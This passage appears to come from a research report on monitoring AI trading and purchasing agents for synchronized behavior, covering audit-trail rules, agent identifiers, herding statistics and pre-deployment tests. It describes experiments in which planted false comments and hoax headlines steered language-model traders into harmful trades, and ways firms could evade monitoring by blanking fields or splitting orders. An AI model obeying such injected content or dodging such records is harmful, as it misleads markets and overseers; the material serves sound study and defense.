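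SEC Commissioner Kara Stein objected to the 50-millisecond limit in 2016, saying that with clocks that far apart, regulators could work out the sequence of only 8 percent of unrelated share trades, Markets Media reported. Unrelated trades matter most for detecting synchronized behavior, which happens between separate firms whose orders are not linked. When orders are linked, regulators know that a broker received an order before passing it on, whatever the clocks show. David Weiss, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, suggested in another Markets Media report that the limit should depend on a firm's speed, perhaps ten times as long as the firm takes to send its fastest order. A firm that can send an order in 500 microseconds would then have a 5-millisecond limit.

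Timestamps accurate to within 50 milliseconds are usually good enough for agents that consult a language model before each order, but not once those agents hand their orders to fast execution software.

### Algorithm codes in Europe

MiFID II, the EU's main rulebook for securities trading, has applied since January 2018 and goes further than the CAT in identifying algorithms. Trading venues must be able to identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm generated each order and who at the firm initiated it. When a firm reports a completed trade to its regulator, it gives one ID for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that carried it out. An algorithm's ID must be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reassign it.

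An investigator can use a firm's algorithm codes to tell two of its algorithms apart, or to follow one algorithm across many shares. Comparing firms is harder because each firm makes up its own codes. If forty firms license the same trading program from one vendor, the program appears under forty unrelated codes. A change in the underlying model may also go unrecorded unless the firm treats it as a new version.

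The decision code also covers only decisions made inside the reporting firm. If a retail customer's own AI agent sends an order through a broker, the report identifies the customer, just as it would if the customer had placed the order manually. When a person and an algorithm both help carry out a trade, the firm names whichever it considers mainly responsible, using criteria it set in advance.

Europe's clock rules were much tighter than the American ones from the start. The MiFID II standard allowed firms 100 microseconds of error for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other algorithmic trading and one second for trading by people. In the example above, Firm B sold 30 milliseconds after Firm A, so clocks that met either algorithmic limit would have recorded the two sales in the right order.

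### What these records leave out

| | US Consolidated Audit Trail | EU records under MiFID II |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and customer | Yes, customers by code | Yes |
| Algorithm | No common code | Yes, by a code each firm invents |
| Underlying AI model | No | No |
| Prompt | No | No |
| Data feeds read | No | No |

If a thousand agents sold the same share because they ran on the same model, regulators in the US and Europe could establish that a thousand customers had sold. To find out why, they would have to ask the firms one at a time. Even then, a broker might know only that its customer had connected some outside software.

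Outside securities markets, there is no common record. A shop's posted price is public, but once it changes, the old price is lost unless somebody saved it. Purchase orders stay in the systems of the two companies involved. In the example of the forty manufacturers, the supplier could see all forty orders and time their arrival by its own clock, which is more than most regulators could do. It still would not know which orders came from software, or that the software had read the same report about a port closure. If the manufacturers had split their orders among ten suppliers, nobody would see all the orders together.

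### Agent identifiers and activity logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggested identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that keep some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the identifiers further. Each would point to a single instance of a system, such as one chat session, and give access to information about the system it belongs to. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare this to identifying aircraft, where it helps to know both which Boeing 747 is involved and what is true of other 747s. They consider identifiers most justified where AI can have large effects, such as in financial transactions.

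Information about the wider system is more useful for detecting synchronized behavior than the identity of the instance. An agent may open a new session for every order, so a monitor that recorded only session numbers would count a thousand orders from one agent as coming from a thousand agents. The identifier therefore has to include the agent's deployer, its model, and a name for the agent that stays the same across sessions.

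Developers of payment systems for agents have begun to build parts of such a record-keeping system. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the main ones in *SoK* as of early that year. ERC-8004, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, was the closest to an identity standard, but it was still a draft with limited use. It would verify an agent's identity, limit its spending, allow its authority to be revoked and let other programs distinguish its transactions from a person's. The most mature system was the Machine Payments Protocol, by the payments company Stripe and the blockchain firm Tempo. It was already in use, but it standardizes only the exchange of a payment request, a credential and a receipt. Coinbase's x402, which lets an agent pay for data or computing as part of an ordinary web request, had early users but was not yet a standard.

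These systems could help establish who authorized a payment and what it was for, but none of the features Mao and colleagues describe would reveal that two buyers run on the same model. Payments on a public blockchain do leave a common, ordered record that anyone can read, unlike ordinary purchase orders. But one firm can use many digital wallets, so a burst of payments from a hundred wallets may come from one agent.

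In August, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) still listed agent identity standards among the gaps it identified for the Australian government. It separates agents under one organization's control from agents on a platform with agreed rules and agents on the open internet. A company can start logging all eight fields for its own agents immediately. A platform such as a broker or an online marketplace could require them as a condition of access, but nobody can require them on the open internet.

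### Cost, evasion and privacy

Cost is an obvious objection given the CAT's history, but the CAT is expensive because it records an enormous number of events. Dividing its first 2025 budget by the number of events in 2024 gives about $1.60 per million events. At that rate, recording every transaction by Robinhood's trading agents would cost less than $50 a day. This estimate is low because it excludes what firms spend on preparing their reports, and a small system would lack the CAT's economies of scale. Full activity logs are also much larger. If each of those transactions involved 100 kilobytes of prompts, news and model output, the log would grow by 3 terabytes a day. Keeping the eight fields for every action, but the full text only briefly, would avoid most of that growth.

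Evasion is a harder problem because the deployer fills in the fields. The model provider could attach a digital signature to each response, certifying which model produced it, and the agent could pass the signature on with its order for the exchange or broker to check. This fails when a firm runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, since there is no provider to sign the responses. A dishonest firm could also obtain a signed response from one model and act on the advice of another.

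Splitting activity among several intermediaries is easier still. US brokers must look out for customers who trade enough to count as large traders but have not registered. The SEC cites an industry group's complaint that this doesn't work, because a broker can't see what its customer does at other brokers. If an agent spreads its orders over five brokers, each broker sees only its own share. Firms whose pricing agents are colluding have a strong reason to leave fields blank, but evasion should be less common among firms that have synchronized by accident, since they have no coordination to hide.

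The CAT's retreat from names to codes offers a usable compromise on privacy. To notice that many agents are acting alike, a monitor only needs codes that show whether two orders share a customer, model or feed. It can ask for names later, when there is a reason. Codes protect trade secrets less well. A firm's feeds and automatic rules come close to a description of its strategy, and a rival who obtained them could copy it or trade against it, even with the names removed. Pooling such records across firms would also raise competition law questions. And a code only reveals a shared feed if every firm uses the same code for it, so someone all the firms trust would have to keep the list.

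## Measuring how closely agents move together

How well a monitor can measure synchronized behavior depends on which records it has. Public prices show only the combined result of everyone's actions. Trade records show how many parties bought and how many sold. A monitor can compare any two agents directly if it has a record of each agent's actions.

### From prices alone

If investors buy or sell the whole market instead of choosing between companies, share prices should bunch together. Chang, Cheng and Khorana (2000), in *An examination of herd behavior in equity markets*, looked for this using the cross-sectional absolute deviation (CSAD), the average distance between individual shares' returns and the market's return on the same day:

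CSAD = (|R₁ − M| + |R₂ − M| + … + |R_N − M|) / N

R₁ to R_N are the returns of N shares, and M is the market return. If five shares return 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent, M is 2 percent and CSAD is 1.2 percentage points. If they return 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 percent, CSAD is 0.12 percentage points.

CSAD normally grows with the size of the market's move, because some shares react more strongly than others. A share that moves 1.5 times as much as the market will be 1 point away from it on a 2 percent day and 2 points away on a 4 percent day. The standard test for herding checks whether CSAD grows less than proportionately. It fits a curve to many days of data:

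CSAD = α + γ₁M + γ₂|M| + γ₃M²

A clearly negative γ₃ counts as herding because it means shares bunch together on the most extreme days. Chang and colleagues found herding in South Korea and Taiwan but none in the US or Hong Kong.

A negative result from this test is weak evidence that there is no herding. Wang and Hudson (2022) point out in *Better Ways to Test for Herding* that shares also move for reasons unrelated to the market, so CSAD is above zero even when the market is flat, and it hardly rises during small moves. This bends the curve upward and can hide herding. In all 500 simulated markets without herding, the standard test indicated the opposite of herding. In simulations with herding, the test missed it in 40 percent of cases. Forcing the curve through zero caught all of these cases, but also falsely detected herding in 26 percent of the markets without it. The simulations included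 market moves of up to 50 percent, so error rates in real markets will differ, but the bias should be in the same direction.

A more basic problem for AI agents is that CSAD compares shares rather than agents. If ten thousand agents all buy the same share, its price diverges from the rest of the market and CSAD rises, as if investors had become more independent. If the agents all buy one electronic component, there is no spread of returns to measure.

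The common-factor share uses the correlations between returns instead. A technique called principal component analysis finds the combination of returns that accounts for as much of the total variance as possible, then a second combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If λ₁ is the variance of the largest component, λ₂ that of the next and so on, the share explained by the first K is:

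(λ₁ + … + λ_K) / (λ₁ + … + λ_N)

Kritzman, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Principal Components as a Measure of Systemic Risk*, named this the absorption ratio and proposed it as an early warning of market stress. They set K to a fifth of the number of assets, according to *Detecting Changes in Asset Co-Movement Using the Autoencoder Reconstruction Ratio* (2020). But Apps (2020), in *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages*, found that the ratio gave no early warning for ten European banks and insurers, although a single component explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in their returns.

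Using a fifth of the components can also hide weak correlation. Suppose 200 series all have a correlation of 0.05 with one another. The first component then explains 5.5 percent of the variance, eleven times as much as if the series were independent. But the first forty explain 24 percent, only slightly more than the 20 percent expected under independence.

Too little data makes the common-factor share look larger than it is. With 200 series and only 100 observations, at most 100 components can have any variance, so the top 40 must explain at least 40 percent of it, even if every series is independent. Statistical corrections can change the result. The one in *Bayesian Analysis of Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) gave higher absorption ratios for US shares during major crises, including 2008 and 2020. A rise in the share also does not show how many assets are involved. *How much diversification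 potential is there in a single market* (2015) describes earlier research that found the first component's share can jump when either a few assets or the whole market become closely correlated.

### From counts of buyers and sellers

With trade records, a monitor can check whether an unusual proportion of a group is on the same side. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, calculated this for each share in each quarter:

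H = |B/(B + S) − p| − AF

B is the number of managers who bought the share on balance, S is the number who sold it, and p is the proportion of buyers across all shares in that quarter. Independent managers rarely split exactly in line with p, so the researchers subtract an adjustment factor, AF, equal to the gap expected by chance. If p is 0.50 and eight of ten managers buy, the gap between the proportion buying and p is 0.30. Chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.12, so H is 0.18. If eighty of a hundred managers buy, the chance gap is only 0.04 and H is 0.26.

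Lakonishok and colleagues applied this measure to 341 managers of US pension money from 1985 to 1989 and found less herding than they expected. The average H was 0.027, meaning that if an even split between buying and selling was expected, about 53 percent of managers traded in the same direction. The median was 0.001. Herding was strongest in the shares of the smallest companies, at 0.061, but these made up a tiny part of the managers' trading.

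Subtracting p removes the kind of unison that matters most in a crash. If 90 percent of managers sell, regardless of the stock, p is 0.1 and H is close to zero for every stock. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot assess herding into or out of the whole stock market, though they attribute this to having data only on funds that always hold shares. A monitor of purchasing agents could avoid the problem by calculating p from ordinary weeks.

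H also counts managers rather than money, so a small sale weighs as much as a huge one. Quarterly data omit anything a manager bought and sold again within the quarter, and purchases in January and March appear simultaneous. Every purchase is also somebody else's sale, so the measure is informative only when applied to part of a market. All agents that run on one model would be a natural group to test, if the records identified the model.

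### From each agent's actions

Pairwise agreement is the share of periods in which two agents did the same thing. In *GeomHerd*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate it over the last 100 steps of a simulated market where 66 agents buy, hold or sell. They link any two agents that agree more than half the time, because unrelated agents would agree about a third of the time if the three actions were equally common.

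Real agents may do nothing most of the time, which makes raw agreement misleading. Suppose two purchasing agents each independently order in one hour out of ten. Both order in 1 percent of hours and neither orders in 81 percent, so they agree 82 percent of the time. A cutoff of 50 percent agreement would link every such pair.

Correlation corrects for this. If two agents each order with probability p, and both order in the same hour with probability q, their correlation is:

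ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The correlation ρ is 0 if the agents are independent and 1 if they always order together. A monitor can average ρ over all pairs, but 200 agents form 19,900 pairs. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) avoids comparing pairs. It rescales each agent's actions to have an average of zero and a variance of one, then adds up all N agents' scaled actions in each period and squares the total. The average of these squares is N + N(N − 1)ρ, so ρ can be calculated from the totals alone, which also helps when firms won't share individual records.

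An average correlation can hide a small group that acts in lockstep. If 20 of 200 agents always act together and the other 180 are independent, the average is just under 0.01. A weak correlation among all 200 could produce the same average. To distinguish these cases, a monitor can build a network that links agents who often act alike, then look for clusters.

Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, measured how closely investors' trading matched, using records of everyone who traded Nokia shares through the Finnish register over 1,300 trading days. They kept the 11,385 investors who had traded on at least 20 days, and labeled each investor's day as mainly buying, mainly selling or roughly balanced. For each pair, they calculated, for example, how likely the two were to share so many buying days if each investor's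 buying days had fallen at random.

Each pair has nine combinations of labels, which makes about 583 million tests in total. The usual 1 percent significance level would have produced up to 5.8 million false links, so the researchers divided the 1 percent by the number of tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Two investors who each bought on 20 of the 1,300 days would share 0.3 buying days on average by chance. Three shared days would pass an ordinary 1 percent test, but the corrected test requires nine.

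Even so, 36,664 pairs passed. In 55 percent of them, the two investors matched in both their buying and their selling, while only 12 pairs consistently took opposite sides. The linked investors formed 356 clusters, the largest with 527 members. A looser correction produced nine times as many links and included almost every investor, so the network's size depends heavily on the threshold.

Tumminello and colleagues did not try to explain why the investors matched. Their test also treats all days alike, so a few very busy days could link investors who have little else in common. Nokia may also be unusual. In *Patterns of trading profiles at the Nordic Stock Exchange* (2015), which used 2003 data, the Nokia network linked 576 individual investors, but most other large Finnish shares had only small, separate clusters.

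### Why a small correlation matters in a large population

A supplier or an exchange has to cope with the total of all agents' actions, and even a slight average correlation can make that total much more variable. If N agents' actions each have variance σ², the variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances and the covariances between agents. Each agent can be paired with N − 1 others, so there are N(N − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both directions. They average ρσ². Therefore:

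Variance of total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average action per agent:

Variance of average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero as N grows, but the first stays at ρ, so adding agents averages out their individual differences and leaves whatever they have in common.

The average action of n independent agents has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above gives the effective number of independent agents:

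n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many agents join. Kohli estimates that the market views of AI wealth-management agents running on today's mix of consumer chatbots would be equivalent to those of about two independent investors, whether the agents served a thousand clients or ten million. This estimate depends on assumptions about how much the models agree and how much each client's circumstances shape the advice.

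Suppose 200 purchasing agents each order in a given hour with probability 0.1, for an average of 20 orders an hour. Each agent's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so if the agents are independent, the total has a variance of 18 and a standard deviation of 4.2. Now suppose the correlation ρ between each pair of agents is 0.05. Two given agents then both order in 1.45 percent of hours instead of 1 percent, a difference nobody watching the pair would notice. But the variance of the total is multiplied by 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, and the standard deviation rises to 14.0. The average number of orders per agent now varies as much as it would with only about 18 independent agents.

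| Agents | Average orders per hour | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.05 | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| 200 | 20 | 4.2 | 14.0 | 18.3 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 13.4 | 135 | 19.8 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 42.4 | 1,342 | 20.0 |

If 20,000 agents act independently, their hourly orders would typically stray from the average by about 2 percent. A correlation of 0.05 between agents would raise that to 67 percent.

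If the 200 agents are independent, an hour with 60 orders is 9.4 standard deviations above average and would practically never happen. With ρ at 0.05, it is only 2.8 standard deviations above. A supplier who assumed independence would mistake the agents' usual behavior for something extraordinary.

Even 2.8 deviations is hard to turn into a probability. On a bell curve, a count that high would occur about once in 450 hours. But if the chance of ordering rises and falls smoothly for all agents together (statisticians often model this with a beta-binomial distribution), 60 or more orders occur about once in 65 hours. Or the agents might be independent except for one hour in 181, when all 200 order at once. The correlation is again 0.05 and the standard deviation 14.0, but the supplier would usually get about 19 orders an hour, occasionally 200, and almost never 60.

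The formula for the effective number also treats all agents as equal in size. If one customer places half of all orders by volume, the total can't be much steadier than that customer's orders. A low effective number doesn't predict a crash by itself, because it doesn't reflect how large the agents' trades are compared with the market. Kohli simulated 240 economies and tried to use measurements from the first half of each simulation to forecast severe selling by agents in the second. The average correlation between agents' orders explained about 1 percent of the differences in that selling, while the variability of their total orders, relative to normal market volume, explained 35 percent.

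### Choosing the time window

A monitor has to decide how close together two actions must be to count as simultaneous. Suppose 200 agents react to the same report, each after a random delay of up to ten minutes. With one-minute windows, any two of them act in the same minute only a tenth of the time, so the monitor misses most of the synchronized behavior. Hour-long windows catch nearly all of it, but they don't show which agents moved first, and they count unrelated orders as simultaneous. It therefore makes sense to calculate the correlation for several window lengths. If it rises as the window lengthens and then levels off, the window length at that point is roughly how long the agents take to react. Shorter windows can also reveal synchronized behavior sooner. In August 2007, trade-by-trade prices revealed the selling a day before it stood out in Khandani and Lo's daily figures.

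A daily routine can look like synchronized decisions. If every agent orders with probability 0.15 during working hours and 0.05 for an equal number of hours at night, the average is still 0.1, but this pattern alone produces a correlation of 0.028, more than half of the 0.05 in the example. A monitor can remove this effect by comparing each hour with the same hour on other days. The correlation left after removing agents' responses to known inputs, such as the time of day, is called the residual correlation. Developers can also measure it in language models before deployment.

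The other choice is how much history to include. A long history makes the estimate steadier but slower to react. In research reviewed in *How much diversification potential is there in a single market*, a longer history made the rise in the first component's share appear later. The 400-day history used in *Dynamical Analysis of Stock Market Instability by Cross-correlation Matrix* (2017) suits slow changes in the stock market, but an hour of panic would barely change the estimate.

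A detector can also miss herding when its history is too short. Yang and colleagues use the shape of the agents' agreement network to detect herding. In simulated runs where agents herded, their main detector flagged none with 50 steps of history, 4 percent with 100 steps, and 22 percent with 200 steps. But at both longer settings, fewer than half of the runs it flagged involved herding, compared with 60 percent of all runs.

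### Why quiet periods understate the danger

Some shared rules can't be detected from data collected in calm weeks, however much there is, because they don't affect trades until prices move far enough. For example, two agents with the same stop-loss rule may look independent for months, until a fall in prices makes both sell at once.

Correlation can also rise under stress without any change in how agents behave. For 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022, Kohli found an average correlation between daily share returns of 0.18 in calm markets and 0.48 in the most volatile tenth of days. By the formula above, the 20 shares count as 4.5 independent ones in calm markets and 2.0 in stress. If each return is the sum of a market-wide part and a company-specific part, doubling the size of the market-wide swings while the company-specific part stays the same raises the correlation from 0.18 to 0.47.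 Bigger common shocks could therefore explain this increase without any herding.

These figures describe share prices, and agents' orders may behave differently, but the effect could be large. If the correlation among the 200 purchasing agents tripled to 0.15 during a shortage, they would be equivalent to six or seven independent agents, and 60 orders would be just 1.7 standard deviations above average. A monitor should therefore estimate correlation separately for calm and stressed periods, and include simulated shocks if it has too few real ones.

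### How many observations are needed

The length of record needed depends on whether the monitor is measuring correlation between one pair of agents or across the whole population. For a single pair with little or no correlation, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√T after T periods. With hourly data, distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 from zero by two standard errors takes 1,600 hours, or more than two months of round-the-clock records.

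Measuring the whole population is much quicker. Kohli shows that if successive periods are independent and the totals follow a bell curve, the relative standard error of the effective number is about √(2/T), or 20 percent after 50 periods and 5 percent after 800. In the example, 50 hours would usually be plenty, because the measured variance of the 200 agents' total orders would typically fall between about 14 and 22 if they were independent, but would be near 197 with a correlation of 0.05.

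Those conditions fail when the correlation comes from rare events. If all 200 agents order together in one hour out of 181, a sample of 50 hours has about a three in four chance of missing every such hour, and the estimated correlation would then be close to zero. A monitor would need about 1,800 hours of records, or two and a half months, to catch ten of these hours. A model provider may update its model several times in that period, so the oldest records may describe agents that now behave differently.

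## Testing before deployment whether agents act alike

Before anyone lets a language model trade or order parts, researchers can give several models the same situations and compare what they do. These situations can include crises that don't yet appear in records from deployed agents.

Comparing raw decisions would be misleading, because two models that make the same trade may have nothing in common except competence. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, every competent trader should buy it. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) therefore removed each model's usual response to the gap between price and value, and compared only what was left.

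### Residual correlation, step by step

The method splits each trade into two parts:

a = λG + r

Here a is the number of shares a model buys (negative if it sells), and G is the gap, the share's value minus its price. The researchers estimate the slope λ, the number of shares the model usually buys per dollar of gap, by fitting a straight line to its trades. The residual r is the part of the trade that the gap doesn't explain.

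Suppose model A usually buys one share for every $2 of gap, and model B buys one for every $1. Three of their many scenarios might look like this:

| Gap | A's usual trade | A's actual trade | A's residual | B's usual trade | B's actual trade | B's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$20 | +10 | +7 | −3 | +20 | +15 | −5 |
| −$10 | −5 | −3 | +2 | −10 | −6 | +4 |
| +$4 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +4 | +5 | +1 |

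In the first scenario, both models buy less than usual, and in the second, both sell less than usual. Something other than the gap is pushing them the same way, perhaps a pessimistic analyst in the first and an optimistic one in the second. If this pattern continued, their residual correlation would be close to 1.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times. The researchers averaged the five trades, calculated the residuals and correlated them for all 21 pairs of models.

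More capable models had more similar residuals. Two models' average score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and whether they came from the same company together accounted for 58 percent of the differences between pairs in how similar their residuals were. Sharing a company had no significant effect. Another measure of capability gave a similar result.

Combining models could therefore cut the variance of the residual by only about half, from 0.021 for a single model to no less than 0.010 for the average of any number of them. That implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5, so by the formula for the effective number of independent agents, the average of even an unlimited number of these models would vary about as much as the average of two independent ones. Kohli reached the same effective number for wealth-management agents from different assumptions.

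The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could shift the whole pattern. The finding about companies is weaker still, because any seven of the eight models Ross and colleagues list (two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) include only three pairs from the same company. No pair consisted of two agents on the same model, which is the case that matters most if thousands of brokerage customers pick the same free option.

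The researchers removed only the response to the price gap, so the residuals also reflect the models' responses to other visible inputs, not just hidden quirks. If two models both sold because the analysts were gloomy, for example, this raised their correlation. To isolate what models share beyond the visible inputs, a tester would have to remove their responses to the trend, volatility and analysts too. Averaging five answers probably raised the correlation further, because it removes much of the randomness that would make two live agents differ, and a live agent may act on its first answer.

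Sixty-four scenarios are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero, but far too few to detect a correlation of 0.05, which can still matter in a large population of agents.

Tests on other tasks also suggest that different companies' models tend to be wrong together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had errors with an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this applies to people too. In a study of over 350 models described in Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

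### When agreement helps a market and when it hurts

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The market contained AI traders, all running on one model, and "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved with the balance of orders:

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of agents

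The constant δ sets how strongly orders move the price. The researchers varied the share of AI traders and measured how much the price differed from the true value.

More AI traders made prices more accurate with all three models tested. When every trader was an AI, the remaining price error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously. It bought about 1.15 shares per dollar of gap, while Gemini bought 1.51.

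The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight comments each round. All eight claimed that the stated fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. An agent that believed this would value a $100 share at about $77 to $80, and would sell at prices where it should buy. In markets with only AI traders, the pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The share of AI orders that pushed the price toward the true value fell from 100 percent with ordinary, mixed commentary to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet.

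The test is close to a worst case. The comments gave an order as well as false information, so the experiment partly measures obedience. They also reached every agent in every round, whereas a real rumor reaches some traders late and others not at all.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed three newer models a single false headline, and all three sold their whole position. They did the same after reading the forged press release that cost Emulex, a US technology company, $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market, 400 agents that made the same decisions as these models crashed the price in every run, because all their orders arrived within one decision cycle. Without a hoax, 400 agents running a model that sold when prices fell still deepened a simulated crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

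### What agents see of one another

In the 64 scenarios, no model had access to the others' responses, so none could copy them. Other researchers have tested for herding by showing agents earlier agents' choices, with conflicting results.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, repeats a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals but replaces them with four language models. In the experiment, a share is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, sees the price and all earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. A trader is herding if it would follow the majority of earlier trades regardless of its hint.

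In the first version of the game, following one's own hint is always best. The models would have made the same trade regardless of the hint in 9 percent of decisions, all of them trades against the majority, compared with 19 percent of decisions for the professionals. In the second version, the price adjusts more slowly, so earlier trades contain information that the price doesn't yet reflect. Copying those trades would have been the best choice in over a third of the models' decisions, but they never did. Their written reasoning suggests this is because they often ignored what other people's trades revealed. In nearly two thirds of cases, they valued the share from the hint alone, at 0.7 × 100 = 70 if the hint was good and 30 if it was bad.

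Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found much more herding. They adapted Music Lab, a well-known experiment with human listeners, for 13 language models. Each agent picked four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without information about others. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far in their group, and half of these groups also saw the songs sorted by popularity.

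To measure how far a group departed from independent judgment, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … + p₄₈ log(p₄₈/q₄₈)

Each p is a song's share of recommendations in the group, and each q is its share among the independent agents. If there were only two songs and independent agents recommended them equally, a group that split 60–40 would have a D of 0.02 (using natural logarithms), and one that split 90–10 would have a D of 0.37. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the human listeners when agents saw only the counts, and four times when they also saw a sorted list.

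Which songs became popular depended largely on chance. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices moved back toward the songs that people liked independently, but the models' choices did not on average when the list was sorted. The comparison with humans is loose because the people listened to music and chose what to download, while the agents read lyrics.

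The agents in the two experiments had very different private evidence, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the results. Hansen and Lee's traders each had a hint of known accuracy and could calculate a value from it. Hashemi and colleagues' agents began with only song titles, so the popularity counts were almost the only useful information they had. A purchasing agent that can read its own firm's stock records is more like the traders, while an agent that picks shares from a list of what other customers are buying is more like the song pickers.

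Agents that don't herd can still act in unison. In the second version of Hansen and Lee's game, three of the four models followed their hint in every decision. Their trades differed because their hints differed. If all eight traders in a session had received the same hint, they would all have made the same trade.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested the effect of shared information. Sixteen agents each had one computing job and could send it to server A, which handled six jobs per round, or server B, which handled two. In one test, the agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, then the ten that A had rejected all switched to B, and then the eight still waiting all went back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, rejected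 agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

In another test, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. In some groups, all agents received the same number, and in others, each received a different one. For two of the models, different numbers spread the requests across both servers and more jobs were completed, although the agents' overall preference for each server barely changed.

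A group's behavior can change even when individual preferences do not. Suppose each of 16 agents has a number, and picks A for three quarters of the possible numbers and B for the rest. If all the agents have the same number, they all pick A three quarters of the time and all pick B otherwise. If each has a different number, about 12 pick A and four pick B every time. Testing the agents individually would show the same preference for A in both cases.

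### How instructions and payoffs change the result

Hansen and Lee made their models herd by telling them when copying was, in theory, the best choice. With these instructions, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions in the second version of the game. The paper describes this as guiding agents to maximize profit, but that goal had little effect by itself. Models told to act as professional traders who maximize their firm's profits behaved much like the others. So did models told that the game's currency was worthless, or that each unit was worth a million pounds. Asking an agent for the highest return may therefore not cause herding, but giving it a rule about when to follow the market could.

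Payoffs can tie agents' choices together even when they can't see one another. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. One who stays receives:

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

W is the number of investors who withdraw, and θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The factor 1.25 reflects the cost of selling assets quickly to pay those who leave. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody leaves, 1.00 when 20 investors leave and 0.79 when 29 do. Leaving is always best when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always best when it is above 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

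Agents with the same model and prompt can still act differently. Thirty agents running on DeepSeek's R1 model received identical prompts that stated θ exactly, yet they disagreed when θ was in the middle range. Some expected the others to stay because that would be best for everyone, while some prepared for the worst and left.

The researchers then gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. Now all thirty reasoned the same way, each assuming that the others would leave if their readings fell below a certain level. When θ was 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, but only because their readings differed. All thirty were following one rule, though a monitor that saw the nearly even split might conclude that they were independent. Their behavior closely matched the theory, which implies that all thirty would leave if θ fell to 0.52.

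*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users compete for something scarce, such as computing time or clinic appointments. In one arrangement each user had a separate agent, and in the other a single coordinator served everyone. When users shared a computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. When the separate agents couldn't message each other, they achieved only 7 percent.

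Inaction was part of the problem. The proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four to sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues measured results rather than correlation, so it isn't clear whether the idle agents held back for the same reason. But a detector that flags only bursts of activity would miss such inaction.

Giving every agent the same instruction can help. In the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. Opus 5 teams managed this for 71 percent of patients, and the coordinator for 84 percent. When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, the teams' success rose to 95 percent. Uniform behavior worked here because the rule specified how to share the resource. If forty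 firms all follow a rule to order more parts when deliveries slow down, they only add to the competition for those parts.

### Does a better model make agents more independent?

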